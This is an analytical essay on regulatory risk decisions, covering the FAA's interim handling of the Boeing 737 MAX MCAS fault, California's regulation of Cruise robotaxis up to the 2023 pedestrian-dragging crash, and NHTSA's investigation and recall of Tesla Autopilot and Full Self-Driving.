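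The method calls for best estimates and explicitly rules out cautious ones. If a failure has never occurred, engineers may estimate its frequency by dividing 0.693 by the exposure. At that rate, there would have been a 50 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Dividing 3.0 by the exposure would instead give the 95 per cent upper bound. The reason given in the draft is that inflated estimates could draw limited staff away from more dangerous defects. Best estimates make sense for ranking many problems, but they give little protection when the decision to keep an aircraft flying depends on a single uncertain input.

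### The estimate of December 2018

The FAA expected that, with the directive in force but MCAS unchanged, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over a 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated wrongly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the other 99 crews were supposed to respond within 10 seconds, amid many alarms.

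The risk to an individual is less clear. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, citing the Transportation Department's inspector general, gives it as 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, "more than twice" the guideline of 1 per 10 million. But 2.68 per million is about 27 times the guideline, so the intended figure may have been 2.68 per 10 million. Only the higher figure exceeds the level at which engineers should consider urgent action under the draft handbook.

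The FAA concluded that 15 crashes would be unacceptable and that Boeing had to change MCAS. It expected the fix by July 2019 and relied on pilots until then. Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, defended this by saying the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that the changes could wait because pilots were "part of the system".

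The decision in December depended on the risk over the next seven months or so. Critics often cite the 15 crashes as proof that the FAA should have grounded the aircraft at once, but that number is a projection for 30 years without a fix, which nobody proposed.

The committee's figures allow a rough estimate of that risk. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, with about 190 deaths per crash. If Boeing had kept delivering aircraft at the same pace, the fleet would have flown about 240 aircraft-years between the board's meeting and July. That gives a 1 in 40 chance of a crash and about five expected deaths. The three-death guideline would have set a deadline in early May 2019. The one-death guideline, which is for preventing a second catastrophic accident, would have set it in early February, a month before the Ethiopian crash.

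So on the FAA's assumptions, the interim plan was somewhat riskier than the draft guidelines recommend, but the calculation is too rough to show that the FAA broke the guidelines in force in 2018.

### The European budget for extra risk

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, offers another way to set a deadline in its guidance to rule 21.A.3B on airworthiness directives. The target for large aeroplanes is no more than one catastrophe from airworthiness causes per 10 million flight hours. An aircraft with an unrepaired defect may exceed this rate for a while, but the guidance limits how much the excess can add to its lifetime average.

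If an aircraft spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk, its average lifetime risk would roughly double. EASA suggests this may not be in the public interest and proposes allowing an average increase of about one third over the basic design risk. To keep the total within 1 in 10 million, the basic design risk can then take up three quarters of that allowance, leaving one quarter for defects awaiting repair.

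As an example, take an aircraft that will fly 60,000 hours. Its lifetime budget for defects is

60,000 × 0.25 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.0015,

or a 0.15 per cent chance of a catastrophe. If the regulator expects ten serious defects over that life, each gets a budget of 0.00015. A defect that adds a risk of 1 in a million per flight hour uses up its budget in 150 hours, about 19 days at eight hours a day. A defect ten times less dangerous can wait 1,500 hours, or about six months.

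EASA allows regulators to consider that grounding aircraft deprives the public of a service, but this loss of service cannot justify a significant long-term breach of the safety target.

At the FAA's estimated crash rate, the budget in this example would have let each MAX fly for about 17 months, assuming 3,000 hours a year. The American guideline of three deaths allowed only five months. That guideline applies to the whole fleet, so it allows less time as more aircraft enter service, while the budget for each aircraft stays the same. The fleet limit is therefore more protective for a product that is spreading quickly. But both deadlines depend on the same estimated crash rate, and if that is a hundred times too low, both are a hundred times too long, or nearly so.

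### Which input was wrong

The FAA's estimate implied that wrongful activations of MCAS would be fairly common but crashes would be rare, because pilots would nearly always recover. If the 1 in 100 was the only conditional probability in the calculation, 15 crashes correspond to about 1,500 wrongful activations, or one per 96 aircraft-years. The fleet flew roughly 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so about one activation would be expected in that time, and at least one happened. The estimated frequency of the failure therefore looks reasonable, but the assumption that pilots would nearly always recover looks badly wrong.

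Two crashes are a small sample, and other crews may have recovered without anyone counting the event. But even if ten other crews had recovered, making 12 in total, two or more crashes would be unlikely if only 1 crew in 100 failed to recover. The chance would be about 1 in 160.

Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption before the second crash. FAA guidance assumes that pilots react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA, so the FAA's engineers may not have known about it. One slow response cannot establish a failure rate, but it should have prompted Boeing to test more crews.

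The FAA knew that most MAX pilots had first heard of MCAS in November 2018. Under EASA's guidance on crew errors, investigators should ask whether the crew understands the system and its logic after normal training, and whether similar events have happened before. MAX crews did not understand MCAS before the Lion Air crash, and it is doubtful that they did afterwards, since the directive required no training on it.

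Checking the FAA's estimate against past experience would also have raised doubts. Under the draft TARAM handbook, engineers should apply their estimate to the exposure so far and compare the result with what happened. Assuming steady deliveries, the MAX had flown about 170 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. At the FAA's rate, the expected number of crashes in that time was 0.018, but there had been one. For the expected number to equal one, about half of all crews would have had to fail. Given the uncertainty in estimating a rate from a single event, the crew failure rate could have been as low as 3 per cent.

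The FAA could point out that the Lion Air pilots flew before the directive was issued, but then the whole improvement had to come from the directive. If half of crews failed before it, a reminder about an existing procedure had to make them about fifty times less likely to fail. Even on the most lenient reading, it had to cut failures by about two thirds. The FAA was treating the directive as a remedy with little evidence of how well it worked.

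The decision to keep flying also relied on a poor estimate of how long a fix would take. Boeing first said about six weeks and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, but the aircraft was still grounded in September 2020. The final work went well beyond the original plan because reviews after the second crash found more problems. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists seven safety issues and a new software architecture that uses both flight control computers. A narrower fix might have arrived sooner, but it would have left some of these issues unresolved.

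The formula is sound for this purpose because it multiplies the right quantities and can produce a deadline. Its weakness is that it treats a guess about pilots the same way as a measured number of aircraft, and readers cannot tell from the final figure which of the two it depends on.

### What the second crash did to the estimate

By the FAA's figures, the chance of an MCAS crash between the first accident and 10 March, when the second happened, was about 1 in 85. The less experience that estimate was based on, the more the second crash should lower confidence in it, as with confidence in a fix.

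Suppose the FAA's estimate that 1 in 100 crews would fail had as much evidence behind it as observations of 100 crews, one of which failed. One more failure would raise the estimate to 2 in 101, and the expected number of crashes over the fleet's life from 15 to about 30. If the estimate had only as much evidence behind it as observations of ten crews, the same failure would raise it to 10 per cent, and the expected number of crashes to 150, or five a year. The FAA's assumption was closer to the second case, since nobody had tested 100 airline crews on this malfunction.

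The actual record after the directive was even worse, with one crash in about 110 aircraft-years. At that rate, the European budget in the example above would run out after about 50 flight hours, or roughly six days, instead of 17 months. One crash leaves the true rate very uncertain, but a regulator could no longer use the original estimate to justify keeping the aircraft in service.

This reasoning assumes that MCAS caused the second crash, which the FAA did not know on 10 March. According to the inspector general, quoted in AVweb, the first flight data were not detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air flight, and early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested a different cause. On 12 March the FAA said its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the aircraft.

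The FAA wanted proof that the crashes were connected, but it had let the aircraft keep flying on the claim that another MCAS crash was very unlikely before July. A second crash shortly after take-off, in a new aircraft with a known and uncorrected fault, was enough to put that claim in doubt. If the true rate was one crash per 110 aircraft-years, flying the whole fleet for three more days carried about a 3 per cent chance of a third crash. The real chance was lower because other countries had already grounded many of the aircraft. By contrast, grounding the fleet for three days would have meant cancelling flights, and the FAA could have reversed the decision if the evidence had pointed to another cause.

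### What later reviews changed

An internal FAA review of MCAS, drafted in February 2019, found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as a sign that the regulations were inadequate. Compliance also does little to show whether an aircraft should keep flying. Under EASA's guidance, an unsafe condition can exist in an aircraft that meets every requirement, and experience in service can disprove assumptions accepted at certification.

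The inspector general also examined the risk assessment. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* lists problems including decade-old guidance, inconsistent training for FAA engineers and a lack of measurable data on human performance. HSToday reports that the inspector general recommended updating the handbook's safety data, reconsidering its numerical guidelines, and training the engineers who make the calculations and the managers who review them. The FAA agreed to all seven recommendations.

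The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the handbook nor the FAA order behind it explained how decision-makers should account for uncertainty in the results. It recommended reporting a range with each estimate, so that a board could see how far the true risk might be from that estimate.

As a partial remedy, the draft handbook recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values when an input rests on judgement, and it names human reliability as an input to vary. For the MAX, changing the pilots' failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would have raised the estimate from 15 crashes to 150. Under the one-death guideline, the time available for a fix would have fallen from eight weeks to about six days, which is too short for any software change.

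But the draft also warns engineers against deliberately conservative estimates, and lets the review board decide how much weight to give the high figure. A board given the same range could still choose the central estimate and let the aircraft fly. A stricter rule would require the operator to support the favourable figure with tests before using it. In this case, that would have meant simulating the failure with ordinary airline crews and counting how many recovered.

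## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: many incidents and the one that ended the permit

In August 2023, California's regulators let Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), expand its service in San Francisco. They had a long list of incidents compiled by the city, but no numerical estimate of the risk like the one the FAA had when it let the 737 MAX keep flying. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a street, an accident unlike those the city had described.

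Two state agencies regulated Cruise. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers.

### Stalled cars and fire hoses

*San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023) lists 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and December 2022, most of them involving Cruise. By June 2023 the city had logged almost 600 incidents involving Cruise and its competitor Waymo, including stalls, erratic driving and traffic violations. The number had risen sharply since March.

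San Francisco firefighters first recorded incidents involving autonomous vehicles on forms for unusual occurrences, but by June there were so many that the fire department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023). The city cited 18 written reports in its comments on a draft CPUC decision released on 11 May, and 55 by 7 August. Growing fleets and the new form may explain part of the increase.

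Driverless cars had blocked fire stations, held up fire engines on their way to emergencies and driven into emergency scenes. One Cruise car ran over a hose in use at a fire. A car that drives over a full hose can burst it and cut off the water. An empty hose can catch in the car's wheels and sweep firefighters off their feet.

Fire crews dealt with each incident as it happened, phoning the company or talking to a remote adviser through the car's window. Cruise counted 177 times it had to send staff to retrieve a car, and said each retrieval took 14 minutes on average. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called this "a 15-minute traffic delay" and weighed it against a large public benefit. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the CPUC that a fire can double in size in one minute.

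The city's emergency managers later began notifying both companies electronically of active fire scenes, and the companies reported software improvements. *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (SFCTA, 2023), a late-October presentation by the county transportation authority, said it was still too early to know whether these changes would work.

The city added up the incidents, but it had no authority over the permits and did not know the exposure. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the City and County of San Francisco complained that neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded emergency crews. The CPUC did not require the companies to disclose this.

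Later in August, Cruise said its cars had interacted with emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in seven months, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. Even if all 55 fire department reports concerned Cruise, that is only about 3 reports per 10,000 interactions. But an ambulance passing in the opposite direction is much easier to handle than a street full of hoses. Assessing the claim that a car stays clear of firefighting requires the number of fire scenes it encounters, which nobody published.

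### The vote to expand and the fire engine

On 10 August the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, with no limit on the size of its fleet. The city had asked the commission to keep the paid service out of downtown and peak hours, let the fleet grow only in steps, and require public data on performance.

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) explains why the city's evidence had so little effect. Commission staff ruled that the city's arguments were not proper grounds for a protest, since a protest may not reopen earlier orders or rest purely on policy objections. Staff assessed whether Cruise's passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable. Cruise argued that the cars' technical performance was the DMV's responsibility. The resolution acknowledged the concerns about emergency crews but left them to future rules.

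John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who regulated the service, said in a CPUC press release that "we do not yet have the data" to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Missing data count against the operator in a safety case, so this gap was a reason to require the data before lifting the limits.

A week after the vote, on 17 August, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. The passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe. Cruise said its car had detected the risk and braked but could not avoid the collision.

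The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The company agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to TTNews' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*. The DMV said it was investigating "recent concerning incidents" and that the limit would stay in place until the investigation ended and Cruise had taken corrective action.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation in December 2022 into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised in traffic. Of the two state agencies, the DMV came closest to treating the incidents as a pattern when it asked for this fleet cut. But each remaining car was still as likely to fail as before, and the cut included no specific measure to keep cars away from emergency scenes. It also depended on Cruise's agreement, whereas California's 2026 regulations provide for graduated restrictions.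 By early October expansion was under discussion again, and the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet.

### The crash of 2 October

The evening before that meeting, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked about a quarter of a second before hitting her, ran over her and stopped.

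Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and filed both reports with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car might have avoided the impact in several ways, but its software could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit.

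The car was more clearly at fault for what it did next. The software had lost reliable track of the woman and wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map made the software reject that spot for stopping. The car began moving again less than two seconds after first touching the woman and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

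On 3 October Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that this was not justified, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Cruise had not yet estimated how rare it was, and the overall record was little evidence of what a car would do with a person underneath it.

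### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and in the meeting with NHTSA he paused the video at the moment of impact and did not resume it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to NHTSA or the DMV, although it appears in notes from a preparatory meeting as the "biggest issue candidly". City officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon, noticed the movement and asked about it.

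Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports to NHTSA. It kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after impact, even hours after its leaders knew this was false.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending the permit for commercial service:

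- The cars were not safe for public operation, because one had tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath and others might also respond unsafely.
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the later movement from another agency.

The order does not mention the stalled cars, the fire hoses or the fire engine. To resume service, Cruise had to show that it had fixed the deficiencies that led to the suspension. It could still test cars with a safety driver.

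Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found it likely that Cruise had played it or tried to, but considered this irrelevant because the company should have explained what happened. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, though it reported some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators.

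The omission damaged Cruise's safety case, whether or not it was deliberate. Regulators depend on the operator to report the number, severity and causes of incidents. With the dragging left out, this crash looked like an unavoidable collision caused by another driver, and any count of failures would have recorded it that way. Once the DMV believed that Cruise had omitted the worst part of one accident, it had less reason to trust the company's other reports.

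If Cruise's incomplete disclosure to the DMV was unintentional, the doubt is about its procedures rather than its honesty. The chief legal officer told investigators that he did not know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman notes that the remote assistance team seemed to know about it almost at once, while the crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. An operator cannot be relied on to report its incidents accurately if it cannot get such information to the people briefing its regulators. The DMV therefore asked Cruise to explain why it had not shared complete data, what it had changed, and how it had tested its technical fix.

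### One serious event in 10 to 100 million miles

Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere on 26 October and filed a recall covering 950 vehicles a week later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had spent about three weeks reviewing past driving and running simulations, and it described the crash as a "singular incident".

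Such a fault may have been an "edge case" for Cruise's existing fleet, but it could have become a regular event in the larger one Cruise planned. Vogt had said in July that San Francisco had room for "several thousand" Cruise cars. The car in the crash had about 5,000 miles on its odometer and had its first work order in June, so if it entered service around then, it was covering roughly 18,000 miles a year. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would drive 54 million miles a year. At Cruise's estimated rates, that fleet would have one of these collisions every ten weeks to 22 months. With 300 cars, roughly the night-time fleet before the August cut, the interval would be between 2 and 19 years.

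Cruise's driving record gives little support to the optimistic end of the range. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. If the true rate were one such collision per 100 million miles, the chance of at least one by then would have been about 5 per cent. Under the Poisson bounds used earlier, one event in 5 million miles is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1.1 million miles, about nine times Cruise's most pessimistic figure. The simulations may have justified a lower estimate, but the recall report gives too little detail to check them.

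The estimate also allows a rough assessment of the decision not to ground the fleet on 3 October. If all 950 cars had covered the same daily distance as the one in the crash, they would have driven about 1.1 million miles by 26 October, with a 1 to 10 per cent chance of another such collision. The actual risk was probably lower, because the whole fleet was unlikely to be in service every day. Vogt and West made the decision before they had even this estimate.

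Cruise issued an update and said that the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had been running it. Road testing could hardly have confirmed that the update worked in general. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such collisions was below even one in 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without one, about six times as far as Cruise had ever driven. Most of the evidence had to come from simulations and track tests, so regulators would again have depended on Cruise to report the results fully.

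### Did the earlier incidents predict the crash?

After the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney recalled in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) that the city had asked for safety requirements before any expansion. Earlier that year, Nicholson had gone further, telling ABC7 News that it was "only a matter of time" before something catastrophic happened.

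But Nicholson feared that someone would be badly hurt or killed because a robotaxi obstructed an emergency crew, which is not what happened on 2 October. The typical complaint was about cars that failed to move, whereas this car dragged a pedestrian by pulling over when it should have stayed still. Nobody could have calculated that risk from a count of stalled cars. Complaints about blocked streets probably did not lead Cruise to design the pull-over response either, since the recall covers software going back to October 2021, months before the stops on the city's list.

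More generally, though, the incidents all concern a claim that a driverless service relies on, that a car in a confusing situation will do nothing dangerous before a human can help. The city had reported that exchanges with remote advisers took too long, and that both companies had attributed some incidents to the advisers' mistakes. In October the car moved before any adviser could intervene. Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making cars wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping safety drivers on board. A regulator investigating the earlier incidents might have asked when a confused car may move on its own, and found the pull-over rule. That is speculative, because none of the incidents the city described involved a car's behaviour after a collision.

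Refusing the expansion in August would probably not have prevented the crash either. Cruise already had permission to offer free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, and the car had no passenger. A smaller fleet would have lowered the chance of such an accident only in proportion to the reduction in miles driven.

Whether or not the earlier incidents predicted the crash, they justified keeping Cruise's cars away from emergency scenes and limiting the fleet's growth until the company disclosed how often the cars failed there. The incidents endangered firefighters and the people waiting for their help, and recorded incidents were becoming more frequent while Cruise planned a fleet about ten times as large.

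### The end of Cruise's robotaxi business

Cruise removed much of its senior leadership and cut its workforce by 24 per cent. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000 over its disclosures and faced a possible fine of $1.5 million.

GM at first tried to rescue the business, and Cruise resumed driving with human supervision in May 2024. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether the cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025. It cited the recall and said that Cruise had ceased business operations and had no automated driving systems left on public roads.

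## Tesla Autopilot: crashes grouped into a pattern and a recall put to the test

NHTSA could close its Cruise investigation because Cruise had no robotaxis left on the road. Tesla's Autopilot, however, stayed in use in about two million cars while the agency investigated whether hundreds of crashes had something in common and, after a recall, whether the remedy had worked.

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, not an automated driving system, so a human driver has to supervise it at all times. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, also makes turns and responds to traffic lights, but the version in customers' cars needs the same supervision. A safety case for either system would therefore depend on the claim that drivers actually supervise it.

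### How NHTSA investigates defects

NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency checks afterwards. For example, Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a conventional steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of its certification the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

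A vehicle that meets every standard can still have a defect. US law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. Whether a risk is unreasonable is a matter of judgement that depends on how often the failure happens and how much harm it can do. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that failures can count as evidence of a defect even when owners misused the vehicle, provided the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse.

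A defect investigation can go through four stages:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators collect complaints and crash reports, question the manufacturer and decide whether to continue.
2. In an engineering analysis, they test vehicles and study the crashes in detail. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.
3. In a recall, the manufacturer reports the defect and provides a free remedy. NHTSA can order this, but manufacturers usually file before it does.
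4. In a recall query, investigators check whether the remedy solved the problem.

NHTSA can also close a case without a recall, even after many repeats. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency ended this four-year evaluation in July 2026 because of the "low demonstrated hazard". The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the vehicles behind them had not come dangerously close. NHTSA added that it had not ruled out a defect. The agency also dropped an evaluation of Tesla's remote-driving feature after six software updates, citing few incidents and low severity, according to The Epoch Times' *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*.

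NHTSA does not issue operating permits, so it could not suspend Tesla's the way California suspended Cruise's. Cars with a suspected defect normally stay on the road during an investigation. The first evaluation of Autopilot began in August 2021, and the recall came 28 months later.

### What manufacturers must report

Much of NHTSA's evidence comes from its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance or automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. For driver assistance, a company must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag deploys. Until June 2025 it also had to report any crash after which a vehicle needed towing, but an amendment removed that requirement for driver assistance and extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes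 from one day to five. A fall in reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the new rule rather than safer cars.

The order covers only crashes, so it requires no report when a car runs a red light without hitting anything. NHTSA has to learn of such violations from drivers, police, journalists or petitions. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla robotaxis, supported by three links to video footage, and lists four incidents and no crashes. A count of violations therefore depends heavily on whether someone saw them and complained.

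Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of their crash reports confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to look for patterns. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary, so nobody outside the company and the agency can tell whether these crashes are cases of the unexpected braking that NHTSA had judged a low hazard. Hill and Parkinson (2026) ran into the same problem in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

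### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot began with crashes into emergency vehicles at the roadside. By June 2022, according to Fortune (2022), the agency had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which injured 15 people and killed one. The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, covering 830,000 cars.

Had investigators kept to that narrow class, the obvious remedy would have been software that recognises flashing lights. But they went on to examine every crash from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone alleged that Autopilot had been in use, 956 in all. They studied 446 of these in detail, using video and data from the cars. For the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

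| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to classify | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
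| Other | 37 | 0 |

Investigators excluded 377 crashes, including 15 of the 29 fatal ones, because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not responsible or the evidence was inadequate. Counting all 29 as Autopilot failures would give more than twice the number of fatal frontal crashes on which NHTSA relied. Drivers do cause some crashes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that in a later fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

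The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured at least 49. Investigators had enough data on 109 of them to measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

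In March 2023, a Tesla in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. In July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Virginia hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path, in a fatal crash. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in time to avoid either crash or make it less severe.

### The driver or the check on the driver

Each of these crashes, considered alone, could be blamed on an inattentive driver. That explanation fits Tesla's position that drivers must supervise its systems constantly and remain responsible. An engineer might find no root cause in the software, because Autopilot was never designed to handle every hazard unaided.

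As a group, the crashes raised doubts about how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. The drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria, yet most did not react until it was too late. NHTSA found this across all versions of Tesla's hardware and in varied circumstances. Because Tesla's check passed drivers who ignored a hazard for five seconds, it cannot support the claim that drivers supervise the car.

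Autopilot's design also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. If the driver adjusted the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. After Autosteer switched off, cruise control could keep the car moving while nobody was steering. Of the 55 crashes of this kind that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. The investigators also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to foreseeable misuse.

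The crashes were direct counterexamples to the disputed claim that Tesla's controls kept drivers engaged, so NHTSA did not need to show that Autopilot was worse than ordinary driving. The comparison with rival systems added evidence that better controls were feasible, which makes the risk harder to defend as reasonable. However, a collection of crashes cannot show how often drivers supervise Autopilot well, or whether it prevents more crashes than it causes. People driving without assistance also hit things they should have seen.

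### The recall and 20 later crashes

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023. It disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024). In its filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy, a software update with five parts. Tesla made some attention warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen. It tightened monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that makes an accidental steering override switch off cruise control as well, so that the car noticeably slows.

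By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8 per cent) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent delivery rate, but it does not measure whether the update keeps drivers attentive.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the engineering analysis because of the recall and at the same time opened a recall query, RQ24009. The agency had identified 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental steering override, so all three types of crash under investigation had recurred.

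The remedy may still have reduced the number of crashes. Investigators counted 216 crashes of these three types in the 13 months to the end of August 2023, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall amount to between four and five a month, an apparent reduction of nearly three quarters. However, the later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the update, whose number was still growing. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the remedy. It could use those figures to test whether the crash rate had fallen, though it would still have to allow for differences in roads and weather.

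Other weaknesses in the remedy were apparent without waiting for more crashes. The setting that slows the car after an accidental override was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera that watches the driver and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla also changed the sensitivity of one part of the remedy after releasing it. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had been done to prove that the changes would improve safety.

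Tesla had also released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and NHTSA asked why it had not included them in the recall. An update outside a recall can improve safety just as much, but it makes the recall's effect harder to measure because either one could have caused a fall in crashes.

More than two and a half years later, NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy works, and the cars have stayed in use throughout. NHTSA used the same type of investigation in November 2026 for Waymo's school bus recall.

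### Full Self-Driving in glare and fog

Meanwhile, in October 2024, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD over four crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. When it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA (2026) estimated that the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and noted six more incidents that might be related.

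Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras. Its software must therefore detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver in time to take over. In the crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either did not detect the impairment or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. In several crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

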